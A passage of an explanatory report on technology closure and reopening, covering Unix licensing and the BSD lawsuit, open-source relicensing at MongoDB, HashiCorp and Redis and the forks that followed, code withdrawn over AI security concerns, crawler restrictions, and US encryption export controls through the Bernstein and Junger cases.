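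The decree supports Wilson on the duty to share, which covered patents and, for companies that took patent licences, technical information. His claim that AT&T was free to sell software is weaker. The decree barred AT&T from every business outside communications unless an exception applied, and selling operating systems to banks probably wouldn't have qualified for one. Wilson was also AT&T's head of software sales when he wrote, so he had a product to promote. Cole knew what users believed and what their licences said, but he didn't take part in AT&T's decisions.

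The order of events is evidence against the popular version. If the decree had required AT&T to share Unix on easy terms, the company could hardly have restricted teaching in 1979 or charged businesses $20,000 or more. After the decree's limits ended, AT&T kept selling source code to universities for a few hundred dollars.

Because the decree kept AT&T from safely building a software business, the company gave up little revenue by letting universities have Unix for the price of a tape, which probably made it more willing to share. Wilson says that close ties with universities also helped Bell Labs recruit, and users sent back corrections that improved the system. Sharing became less attractive once businesses were paying for licences, even before the break-up.

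### Berkeley, GNU and the lawsuit

Thompson helped install Unix at the University of California, Berkeley, during a sabbatical there in 1975. A graduate student, Bill Joy, began mailing tapes of Berkeley's additions to other universities as the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD. In late 1978 Bell Labs sent Berkeley the 32V version of Unix under a special research agreement, and within about a year BSD was a complete operating system. Berkeley then used US Defense Department money to add the communication protocols that the internet still runs on.

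BSD still contained AT&T code, so only AT&T's licensees could get it. Berkeley also asked people who worked on it to sign an *Agreement for Access to Proprietary UNIX Software*, which required them to keep secret anything not already public. As source licences became more expensive, users asked for the parts Berkeley had written. Berkeley released its networking code separately in 1989. Volunteers rewrote most of the remaining AT&T programs, and in 1991 the university published a nearly complete system that anyone could copy. A new company, Berkeley Software Design (BSDi), added the missing parts and sold the result, with source code, for about $1,000.

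AT&T's subsidiary Unix System Laboratories sued BSDi in 1992 and soon added the university, alleging that they had used its code and trade secrets. The university countersued. AT&T had put Berkeley's networking code into its own Unix and, as Kelty notes, had removed the copyright notice that Berkeley's licence required. In March 1993 a federal judge refused to stop BSDi's sales while the case went on. He doubted that AT&T still had a valid copyright in 32V, which it had distributed without copyright notices.

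Novell, a software company, bought Unix System Laboratories later that year and settled in early 1994. Berkeley removed three files out of about 18,000, made small changes to others and added AT&T's copyright notice to about 70. It published the cleared version that June. Cole remembers the case as one AT&T lost in court because a company cannot keep secret what it has let universities teach. The judge's early ruling leaned that way, but the case settled before any court finally decided the question.

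Other programmers avoided AT&T's code altogether. In 1983 Richard Stallman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced GNU, a free system compatible with Unix. AT&T's terms were only part of the reason, and Salus puts more weight on Symbolics, a company that grew out of work at Stallman's laboratory. By 1991 GNU had a compiler and most of the other tools it needed, but no working kernel. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki who had been using Minix, wrote one that year, called it Linux, and put it under GNU's copyleft licence in 1992.

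Between 1992 and 1994, anyone who wanted a free Unix-like system could choose Berkeley's or Linux, but only Berkeley's faced a lawsuit that might have led a court to block it. The lawsuit very likely helped Linux, though it is impossible to say how much. Linux was already attracting programmers before the suit began, partly because it ran on ordinary personal computers.

AT&T kept legal control of most of its own code for as long as the code was worth much, but it lost control of the design, which outsiders had learned from the source and could write again. Later owners reopened the old versions. According to Spinellis's *The 1980s Research Unix Editions Are Now Available for Study*, Caldera, a software company, licensed the editions up to the Seventh for free distribution in 2002. In 2017 Alcatel-Lucent and Nokia Bell Labs promised not to enforce their copyright against non-commercial use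 of the next three editions.

### IBM's slower closing

IBM stopped sharing source code even though no decree or break-up forced it to. In the 1960s IBM, like most manufacturers, included software with its computers at no separate charge. When Informatics priced a business program at $30,000 in 1967, potential buyers were astonished. IBM decided in 1968 to sell software separately and began in 1969. Kelty attributes the decision partly to antitrust pressure, since the government regarded the bundling of programs with machines as monopolistic. Antitrust law thus encouraged IBM to treat software as a product while discouraging AT&T from doing so.

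Many IBM customers continued to receive source code, which they used to fix faults and adapt programs to their own needs. In 1983 IBM announced that it would supply new software only in binary form, and it extended the policy to more products over the following years. The government had dropped its long antitrust case against IBM in January 1982, on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, but the timing is only weak evidence that the case had been holding IBM back. The clearest public sign that IBM might one day want to protect its code was separate pricing, which had begun fourteen years before the 1983 announcement.

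## Why did software companies abandon their open-source licences?

From 2018 onwards, a series of software companies stopped releasing their main products under open-source licences. Most sold databases or tools for running other companies' computer systems. Unlike AT&T with Unix, they were under no antitrust order when they chose openness. They had given the software away to attract users, and earned money from support, extra features and hosting. But an open-source licence also lets a cloud company host the software and charge for it, and Amazon, Google and others did so on a large scale. By late 2024, Foster counted about 18 projects whose owners had moved them to terms that do not qualify as open source.

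| Company | Old licence | New licence | Date | Stated reason | Fork | Return to an open licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | AGPL | Server Side Public License (SSPL) | October 2018 | The AGPL's conditions for hosted services were unclear | None | None |
| Confluent (some components) | Apache 2.0 | Confluent Community License | December 2018 | To stop rivals selling the components as a hosted service | None | None |
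| Elastic | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic License | January 2021 | Amazon profited from Elasticsearch without collaborating | OpenSearch | AGPL added, August 2024 |
| HashiCorp | Mozilla Public License (MPL) | Business Source License (BSL) | August 2023 | Other vendors used the code without contributing much | OpenTofu, OpenBao | None |
| Redis | BSD | SSPL or Redis Source Available License | March 2024 | Cloud providers took most of the sales | Valkey | AGPL added, May 2025 |

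The AGPL is a network copyleft licence, and the MPL is a weak copyleft licence. When Elastic and Redis returned to open source, they kept their restrictive licences and let users choose the AGPL instead.

### What the new licences require

The AGPL already required a company that modifies a program and lets other people use it over a network to publish its modified version. According to MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ*, the market was confused about when this requirement applied, so MongoDB wrote a broader one into the SSPL. Anyone who offers SSPL software, modified or not, to others as a service must publish the source code of the entire service under the SSPL, including the programs used for monitoring, backup, storage and user accounts.

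A cloud company would therefore have to give away much of the system that runs its business. It may also be unable to comply, because it has no right to relicense the parts of that system that belong to other people. Horowitz (2018), in *Approval*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's review list, acknowledged the complaint that compliance was not feasible and proposed a revised licence on MongoDB's behalf. After MongoDB withdrew the licence from review, the original version stayed in use, and Redis adopted it in 2024. In practice, a cloud company has to buy a commercial licence, stay on an old version of the software or find other software.

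The Business Source License, which MariaDB developed in 2013, is a restrictive licence that later converts to an open one. The software's owner chooses which production uses to permit, when the restrictions end, and which open licence then applies. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* permits production use except in a paid product that competes with HashiCorp's own paid versions. The restrictions last four years, according to a set of notes also titled *Business Source License*, and the code then comes under the MPL. This period applies separately to each release, so a version published in October 2023 becomes open in October 2027. Competing paid products can therefore use only HashiCorp code that is at least four years old.

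The last open version of a program stays usable for longer if the company keeps supplying security fixes for it under the old licence. MongoDB (2018) applied the SSPL to every later release, "including patch fixes for prior versions", so users who wanted those fixes had to accept the new terms. HashiCorp's competitors also lost access to future patches. But Redis promised to keep supplying critical fixes for old versions under the BSD licence until it released version 9.0.

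### Who has the right to relicense

MongoDB and HashiCorp could relicense copyleft code because outside programmers had signed contributor licence agreements giving the companies broad rights over their work. Dmitrenko (2026), in *Why Memory Components Fail*, says every relicensing in his catalogue of open-source projects used this mechanism. Redis seems to be an exception. In its announcement, Redis (2024) told contributors they would have to sign an agreement "going forward", which suggests many had not signed one before. Redis didn't need earlier contributors to sign because its code was under the BSD licence, which is permissive.

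Confluent could change the licence only on software it owned. Its founders had created Apache Kafka, a widely used system for passing data between programs, but Kafka belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, a charity. Confluent relicensed some of the tools around Kafka, while Kafka kept its open-source licence.

A foundation can also stop a company from taking back a project it has donated. In April 2025 Synadia tried to take NATS, a messaging system, out of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and put it under the BSL. Synadia employed most of the experts on NATS, but it had transferred the trademark when it donated the project. It could have relicensed its own future code, but not under the name that users knew. After several weeks of argument, NATS stayed under the Apache licence and Synadia kept the right to sell a separate product.

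### HashiCorp and OpenTofu

HashiCorp's best-known product, Terraform, sets up servers and networks from instructions in text files. When the company sold shares to the public in 2021, its founders wrote in the prospectus that open source had "always played a critical role in infrastructure software", according to Runtime's *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL*. On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp (2023) announced that it would release future versions of Terraform and its other main products under the BSL.

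HashiCorp said it spent tens of millions of dollars a year developing its open-source products, and that other vendors used the work for their own commercial goals without "material contributions". Dmitrenko lists HashiCorp among the companies that blamed competition from cloud providers, but HashiCorp praised those providers as close partners in its announcement. The vendors it cut off were mostly much smaller companies, such as Spacelift and env0, that sold services for managing Terraform.

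Those companies had the most to lose. They and other users signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the decision, and by late August it had signatures from more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals. Edge thought a fork was a sensible response (*HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*, 2023). The organisers announced one, later named OpenTofu, on 25 August. According to Voss in *The Terms You Did Not Sign*, the Linux Foundation, a neutral industry body, accepted it on 20 September. In January 2024 the group released a version that could replace Terraform directly.

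Foster's figures show that OpenTofu was an unusual fork of Terraform. In the year before the licence change, only two people outside HashiCorp had made five or more code submissions to Terraform, and together they added 84 lines. HashiCorp's employees added more than 200,000. None of the 31 people who made at least five submissions to OpenTofu in its first year had contributed to Terraform before, so they had to learn the program while maintaining it. Although a foundation runs OpenTofu, the project relies heavily on three companies. Spacelift's employees wrote 55% of the new lines, and Spacelift, env0 and Scalr together wrote about 80%.

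HashiCorp had almost no outside programmers to lose when it abandoned its open licence. In terms of the open-or-close inequality, the value of outside contributions was already close to zero, which helps explain why closing seemed to have little downside. HashiCorp did not return to an open licence. IBM agreed to buy the company for $6.4 billion in April 2024 and completed the purchase in February 2025.

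### Redis, Valkey and the return to open source

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory, which makes it very fast. In 2018, the company behind it promised that the core program would always stay under the BSD licence. It restricted its add-on modules instead, and sold the more advanced features separately. On 20 March 2024, it broke the promise and put the core under the same restrictive terms as the modules.

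Redis said that it had sponsored "the bulk of development" of its software, while most commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers. Its claim about development depends on how contributions are measured. In the year before the licence change, Redis employees added 80% of the new lines of code, but Foster notes that a few very large changes inflated this figure. Regular contributors from outside the company made 54% of the code submissions, while Redis's own regular contributors made 28%. The outsiders worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, including some of the cloud providers that Redis was complaining about.

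All of these regular outside contributors stopped contributing to Redis within six months. Eight days after the announcement, several of them started Valkey, a fork of Redis under the Linux Foundation. They already knew the code and had their employers' public support. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) found that 52 people at 13 companies made at least five submissions to Valkey in its first year, and that 22 of them had previously worked on Redis.

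Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of Redis, rejoined the company in November 2024 and wrote a new feature for Redis. He said he wanted that code to be open source, in a statement that appears in LWN's *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*. The company added the AGPL as a licence option on 1 May 2025. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, chief executive Trollope (2025) wrote that the earlier licence change had hurt the company's relationship with its community but had "achieved our goal", since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork.

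In 2024, Redis said it expected cloud providers to sign licensing agreements in order to offer new versions, and Microsoft publicly agreed to keep working with it. Redis's public plans did not include a free, well-staffed competitor. The largest hosts no longer get Redis's new work for free, but the competitor gives them less reason to pay for it.

Redis only partly restored its earlier terms. Unlike the earlier BSD licence, the AGPL does not let anyone build a closed product on Redis. Redis also still requires contributors to sign an agreement that lets it change the terms for later versions again. Valkey kept the BSD licence, and no single company controls the project, which makes a similar licence change less likely there.

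### Did cloud companies take the revenue, and did relicensing get it back?

ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”* reports the companies' case bluntly. Messick, speaking for Redis, said Amazon and Google used their market power to profit from open source "without giving much back". He said a large American company had recently discovered that it had used Redis for years while paying Google. He didn't name the company, but the complaint is plausible, because a business that already buys its computing from Amazon can add a database with a few clicks and may never deal with the people who wrote it.

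Critics put more weight on investors. Foster argues that companies relicense when shareholders want more profit from a product that has already become popular. She quotes the software researcher Dirk Riehle, who thinks vendors relicense once they have less need for the goodwill of open source. The two explanations are compatible, since investors would have less reason to complain if no other company were selling the product.

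Hosts contributed a great deal of work to Redis but very little to Elasticsearch, a search program. Elastic's own employees wrote about 96% of the new lines in Elasticsearch in the year before the company changed the licence. But Elastic had never had much of an outside community, so Amazon's small contribution isn't clear proof of freeloading. Once Amazon had to maintain its own fork, OpenSearch, it did most of the work. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the new lines in the fork's first year and 63% in the year to September 2024, when Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation.

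RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compared the finances of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, the companies with public accounts. Revenue kept growing after each licence change. It did not grow noticeably faster than before at the first three companies, and Confluent had no public accounts from before its change to compare. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was making a profit.

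This counts against the idea that relicensing produces a quick jump in sales. It doesn't show that relicensing failed, because nobody knows how the companies would have done under their old licences. Revenue could have followed the same path whether a new licence prevented a slowdown or had no effect. RedMonk made this point and disclosed that three of the four companies were its clients.

The forks probably took some users from the original projects. Foster (2026) used bookmarks and copies on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough measure of use. By this measure, interest in the original projects fell after relicensing, most clearly for Terraform and Redis. But people bookmark software they never run, and large paying customers may behave differently.

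### How often it happens

Dmitrenko followed 105 open-source data and AI projects from January 2018 to May 2026. He looked for any event that reduced what outsiders received, including licence changes, features moving into a paid product and owners abandoning projects. The results depended heavily on who controlled the project and how it was funded.

| Projects | Number | With at least one closing event |
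|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 25 (24%) |
| One company in control, funded by venture capital | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| Run by a foundation, without venture capital | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |

Whether the original licence was permissive or copyleft made almost no difference among projects that one company controlled. Copyleft is meant to keep code open, but a contributor agreement exempts the company from the conditions that everyone else must obey.

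The exact percentages call for some caution because Dmitrenko chose the projects mainly from lists of popular or foundation-backed software and added a few by hand, including two that he knew had had such events. Companies that attract venture capital may also differ in other ways from projects that join foundations. Still, the two added cases are far too few to explain the gap. In his sample, 15 projects changed to a source-available licence, and none of them was run by a foundation.

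Nearly half of the closing events he recorded involved no licence change. In February 2024 Buoyant, which employs all the main developers of the networking tool Linkerd, stopped publishing stable versions outside its commercial product. The source code stayed under the Apache licence, and the foundation that holds the project could do nothing about it. In April 2026 Mem0, which makes memory software for AI agents, removed a type of data storage from its open package and moved some related features to its hosted service. Foster adds the case of Puppet, a tool for managing servers. Its owner, Perforce, made development and releases private without changing the licence, and users responded with a fork called OpenVox.

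Some movement has also gone the other way, with InfluxData returning its database InfluxDB to permissive licences in January 2025. Cockroach Labs, by contrast, replaced its open licence with the BSL in 2019 and moved to a fully proprietary licence in 2024.

### Closing code because of AI

In 2026 owners began to cite AI as a new reason for closing their code, because it had changed what other people could do with public code. Cal.com, the scheduling company, is the clearest commercial example. Three months before it closed its code, a security database published a flaw in the software with the maximum severity score of 10. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), an attacker could take over any user's account by supplying that user's email address. WhyOps reports that an AI security tool found this flaw and others that leaked bookings. Cal.com had fixed the problem by 14 April, when it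 announced that it was closing its code.

So Pumfleet had good reason to worry about AI and security, but it is less clear that closing the code was a good response. The website It's FOSS objects that defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws. And the code behind Cal.com's own service already differed so much from the public version that the public code was an unreliable guide for attackers, so closing it protected the service less than Cal.com implied in its announcement. Cal.com may also have had commercial motives, though nothing in its statement suggests any.

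NHS England, which runs England's health service, took a similar step on a larger scale. Digital Health News obtained guidance telling staff to make all code repositories private by default from 11 May, with public access only in exceptional cases (*NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026). This reversed a policy under which other organisations could reuse the health service's software. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reports that the withdrawal was still going on in late November, even though NHS England's own service standard requires new code to be open and reusable.

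The main objection to closing the code is that it had already spread. shkspr.mobi's *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) reports an effort to back up every NHS repository and notes that AI tools can also probe live websites and finished programs. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) argues that secrecy only reduces the number of people who can help find and fix problems.

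The UK government's guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, largely agrees with the critics, but it concedes that public code can help attackers work faster, especially when it is poorly maintained, and that AI may increase this advantage. It recommends keeping code open by default and closing it only where publication creates a specific, credible risk. It also warns that closing can become permanent. Once a team works in private, it stops preparing its code for outside readers, and the work needed to publish again keeps growing. Cal.com, which hopes to reopen its code one day, faces the same difficulty.

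Fear of AI copying has led to smaller restrictions. AI can now use a thorough set of tests, which describes what a program must do, to write a new version from scratch that may not be bound by the original's licence. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, reports that the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, decided in February to move their tests to a private repository. They were apparently reacting to Cloudflare's use of AI to rebuild a popular web framework in a week. In November the volunteers behind Asahi Linux, which runs Linux on Apple computers, moved their code from the MIT licence to the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) links the decision to people using AI to strip licences from code. The GPL adds conditions, but it is still an open-source licence.

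### Websites that turn away crawlers

Website owners have restricted access for a similar reason. AI developers train their models partly on text that automated programs, called crawlers, collect from public websites. An owner can ask some or all crawlers to stay away by posting a file called robots.txt, or forbid crawling in the site's terms of service. The pages usually remain open to human readers.

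*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined these restrictions on about 14,000 web domains that supply common AI training datasets and found a sharp increase from 2023 to 2024. In C4, a large public collection of web text, robots.txt files came to fully restrict about 5% of all the text and about 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection. This is much higher than the 5% partly because many site owners forbid crawling in their terms but not in robots.txt, the file that crawlers read.

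Neither kind of restriction takes back text that crawlers have already collected. Many people have copies of C4, which consists of pages from 2019. Crawlers can also ignore a robots.txt file, since it is only a request. But the restrictions matter more for new text than a licence change does for software, because developers can fork an open program and continue it themselves but cannot do the same with a newspaper. Developers who comply keep the old articles and have to negotiate for new ones.

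## Can a government take back published research?

Governments sometimes try to close technologies they do not own. The United States tried this with cryptography after university researchers began publishing in a field that intelligence agencies had long had almost to themselves. It never managed to withdraw research already in print, and by 2000 it had given up most of its controls on later work. Nuclear secrecy was more effective, although the first attempt failed within weeks. Secrecy worked mainly where the research was still unpublished or where using it required materials that few countries could make.

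### The 1977 letter

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography". Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key first. Diffie and Hellman showed how they could agree on one over a line that anybody might be tapping. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, accepted that they had used no classified material. But according to the agency's internal history, quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA still regarded the technique as classified, and "[n]ow it was out in the open."

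The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a practical system built on similar principles. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. The NSA had missed a chance to obstruct this work when it reviewed and approved Rivest's application for the government grant that paid for the research. According to the agency's history, the application's wording was too general for anyone to spot the threat.

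In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He claimed that publishing articles on the subject could break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules that require a licence to export weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the agency's director on the day Meyer wrote the letter, denied trying to suppress academic work. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

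Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. Schwartz thought he could. The rules on classified information did not seem to cover unclassified research. A broad reading of the arms export law might treat a public talk as an export, but a prosecution on that basis might fail under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Schwartz warned that if Hellman was convicted, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

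At the conference that October, Hellman presented two papers on behalf of his students, who stood beside him. Schwartz had advised this because the university could more easily justify defending a professor than a student. The government took no action. In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Schneier (1996) judged that these inventors had arguably done more for foreign cryptography than anything released later.

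### Secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

The government had a stronger power over inventors who wanted patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency could have the Patent Office order an applicant not to disclose an invention. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he explained the principles of his device to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reason, no end date and no means of appeal.

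Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Inman explained this decision as choosing to "err on the side of national security", according to the NSA history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Both cases attracted protests and wide press coverage. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October.

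Most such orders attracted no attention. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that between 4,100 and 5,100 had been in force at any time over the previous two decades. An order required only an agency head's opinion that disclosure would harm national security. No court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate, and inventors had filed just 29 claims for compensation since 1945.

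Davida and Nicolai were therefore unusual in getting their orders lifted so quickly, probably because they were outsiders who complained in public. But the Act was poorly suited to restricting academic research. The committee noted that an inventor could avoid the risk of an order by publishing and giving up the patent, which is a much smaller loss for a professor than for a company. An order could not make an invention secret again once it was in print.

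### Voluntary review

An NSA panel, asked by Inman what to do about public cryptography, offered him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which made nuclear information secret regardless of who produced it. The agency's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and President Carter's administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

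The NSA also tried to control research through grants. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic research, that publishing the results of projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest could seriously damage national security. He suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about funding the work instead. Adleman protested, fearing that his results would be classified. The foundation funded him itself but required him to report anything that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to this wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981 on revised terms.

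Meanwhile the American Council on Education, which represents universities, had set up a nine-member group to find a compromise. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it. Its members had no security clearances, so they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

Under the plan the group recommended in 1981, authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could publish anyway or appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems,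 and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers. It objected to two, and both cases were settled to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein attributes this partly to the field's small size. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency also understood the subject as well as the authors did. However, the record covers only papers that authors chose to submit, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before it could react.

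The arrangement lasted about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The arrangement had never given the NSA a veto, so it is better evidence that a small profession will consult an agency than that an agency can control publication.

The NSA had more success with technical standards. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses widely adopted. The agency wanted IBM to shorten the cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Companies hesitated to sell products that did not follow the official standard, so the agency could influence what people used without stopping anyone from publishing something better.

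### The munitions rules and the 40-bit key

Products were also easier to control than papers, because a software company needs customers and cannot easily hide its exports. American law treated encryption as a munition, and a company needed State Department permission to sell it abroad. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to quickly approve programs that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of no more than 40 bits. Netscape, for example, produced a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

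A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker must try the keys one by one. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so the attacker has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many keys to try. A 128-bit key has 88 more bits than a 40-bit key, which makes the number of possible keys 2⁸⁸, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶, times as large.

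In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a computer that, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, tried 92 billion DES keys a second. The table assumes the same speed for every key length.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 51 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
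| 75 bits | 3.8 × 10²² | 13,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

An attacker needs about half these times on average. The machine found its first 56-bit key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. Breaking a 40-bit key didn't require special hardware. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to break one that protected a Netscape message, using about 120 ordinary workstations and two larger computers.

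The 75-bit row comes from *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, January 1996), which considered attackers who could afford many machines. It recommended at least 75 bits for data already in use and 90 bits for new systems that had to stay secure for 20 years (IEEE, *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security*, 1996). A software trade association whose members wanted to export stronger products commissioned the paper, but its arithmetic does not depend on who paid for it. The permitted key was 35 bits shorter than the 75-bit minimum, which made it about 34 billion times easier to find.

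### PGP and the meaning of "export"

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Others soon posted it on the internet, and it spread abroad. Federal investigators examined for three years whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether a person exports a program by putting it on an American computer that foreigners can reach.

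At the end of 1996, the US government moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. These rules treated posting encryption software online as an export unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. Printed code was exempt, although officials reserved the right to restrict print that a computer could easily scan. Supporters of the encryption program PGP had already published its source code as a book. In 1997 they exported printed copies of a new version, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

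### What the courts decided in *Bernstein* and *Junger*

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to make a point about export rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions condense data in a way that is impractical to reverse, and Snuffle showed how to turn one into an encryption method. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department nevertheless told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the code, instructions in English and an academic paper about the method. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department dropped the licence requirement for the paper.

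Bernstein won in the trial court three times between 1996 and 1997. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and on 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction that blocks speech before it occurs.

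They gave three connected reasons. First, the rules applied directly to scientific expression, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, as economists use graphs. Second, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited their discretion. Third, the procedure lacked adequate safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but a referred application could wait indefinitely, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court.

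Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought most people wanted encryption code for what it did and would never read it. He regarded exporting the code more as conduct than as speech, and would have let Bernstein challenge only how officials had applied the rules to him.

The majority described their decision as narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. The government had not tried to prove that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate and serious harm, and such proof might have justified even a prior restraint. The decision also left room for a licensing law with clear criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court.

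The Ninth Circuit withdrew even this narrow decision on 30 September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then changed the rules, and the court sent the case back without rehearing it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, he lost in July 2003 because the judge found that he lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a lawsuit. The withdrawn appeal ruling is not binding on any court, though it is usually the one people have in mind when they cite *Bernstein*, as they often do, as the case that made code free speech.

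The other appeal ruling still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to export it in electronic form. A trial judge upheld the rules. On 4 April 2000, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three nearby states, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

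The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without striking down the rules, telling the trial court to examine the amended version and decide whether Junger could still challenge it. It added that code's practical function matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. The government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce that harm. Neither appeal court decided how the First Amendment applies to software that people run without reading, a question that would matter for any control on AI model weights.

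### The rules of 2000 and what survives

On 16 September 1999, two weeks before the court withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion, the White House announced that it would loosen the encryption export rules. The government had already been easing them for three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* says that when responsibility for encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department in 1996, the government eased controls on products for banks and on products with "key recovery", which let officials obtain the keys. In 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products and scaled back its demands for key recovery.

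The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to individuals and businesses after a technical review. They still needed a licence to sell to foreign governments, unless the product was a widely available retail one. Sales to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained restricted. Programmers who released source code without charging for its commercial use needed no review. They only had to email the bureau the code's internet address by the time they posted it, and people who later downloaded the code did not have to notify the bureau.

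The lawsuits probably influenced the treatment of source code, which Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. They do not explain why the government also freed finished products, which neither of them was selling. The main pressure for that change came from business. The bureau said the new policy would give American companies opportunities abroad. It also noted their concern that the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members, and promised that American exporters would not be disadvantaged.

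Some controls, including the Invention Secrecy Act, remain in force. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, last updated in February 2025, exporting many kinds of encryption to any country except Canada still formally requires a licence. Most products qualify for an exception, though officials must first classify some or receive a report on them, and sales of more sensitive products to foreign governments can require individual permission. The rules do not cover published source code that uses standard cryptography. Anyone who publishes code with non-standard cryptography, such as a secret method or one that no recognised standards body has approved, must send officials the code or its web address.

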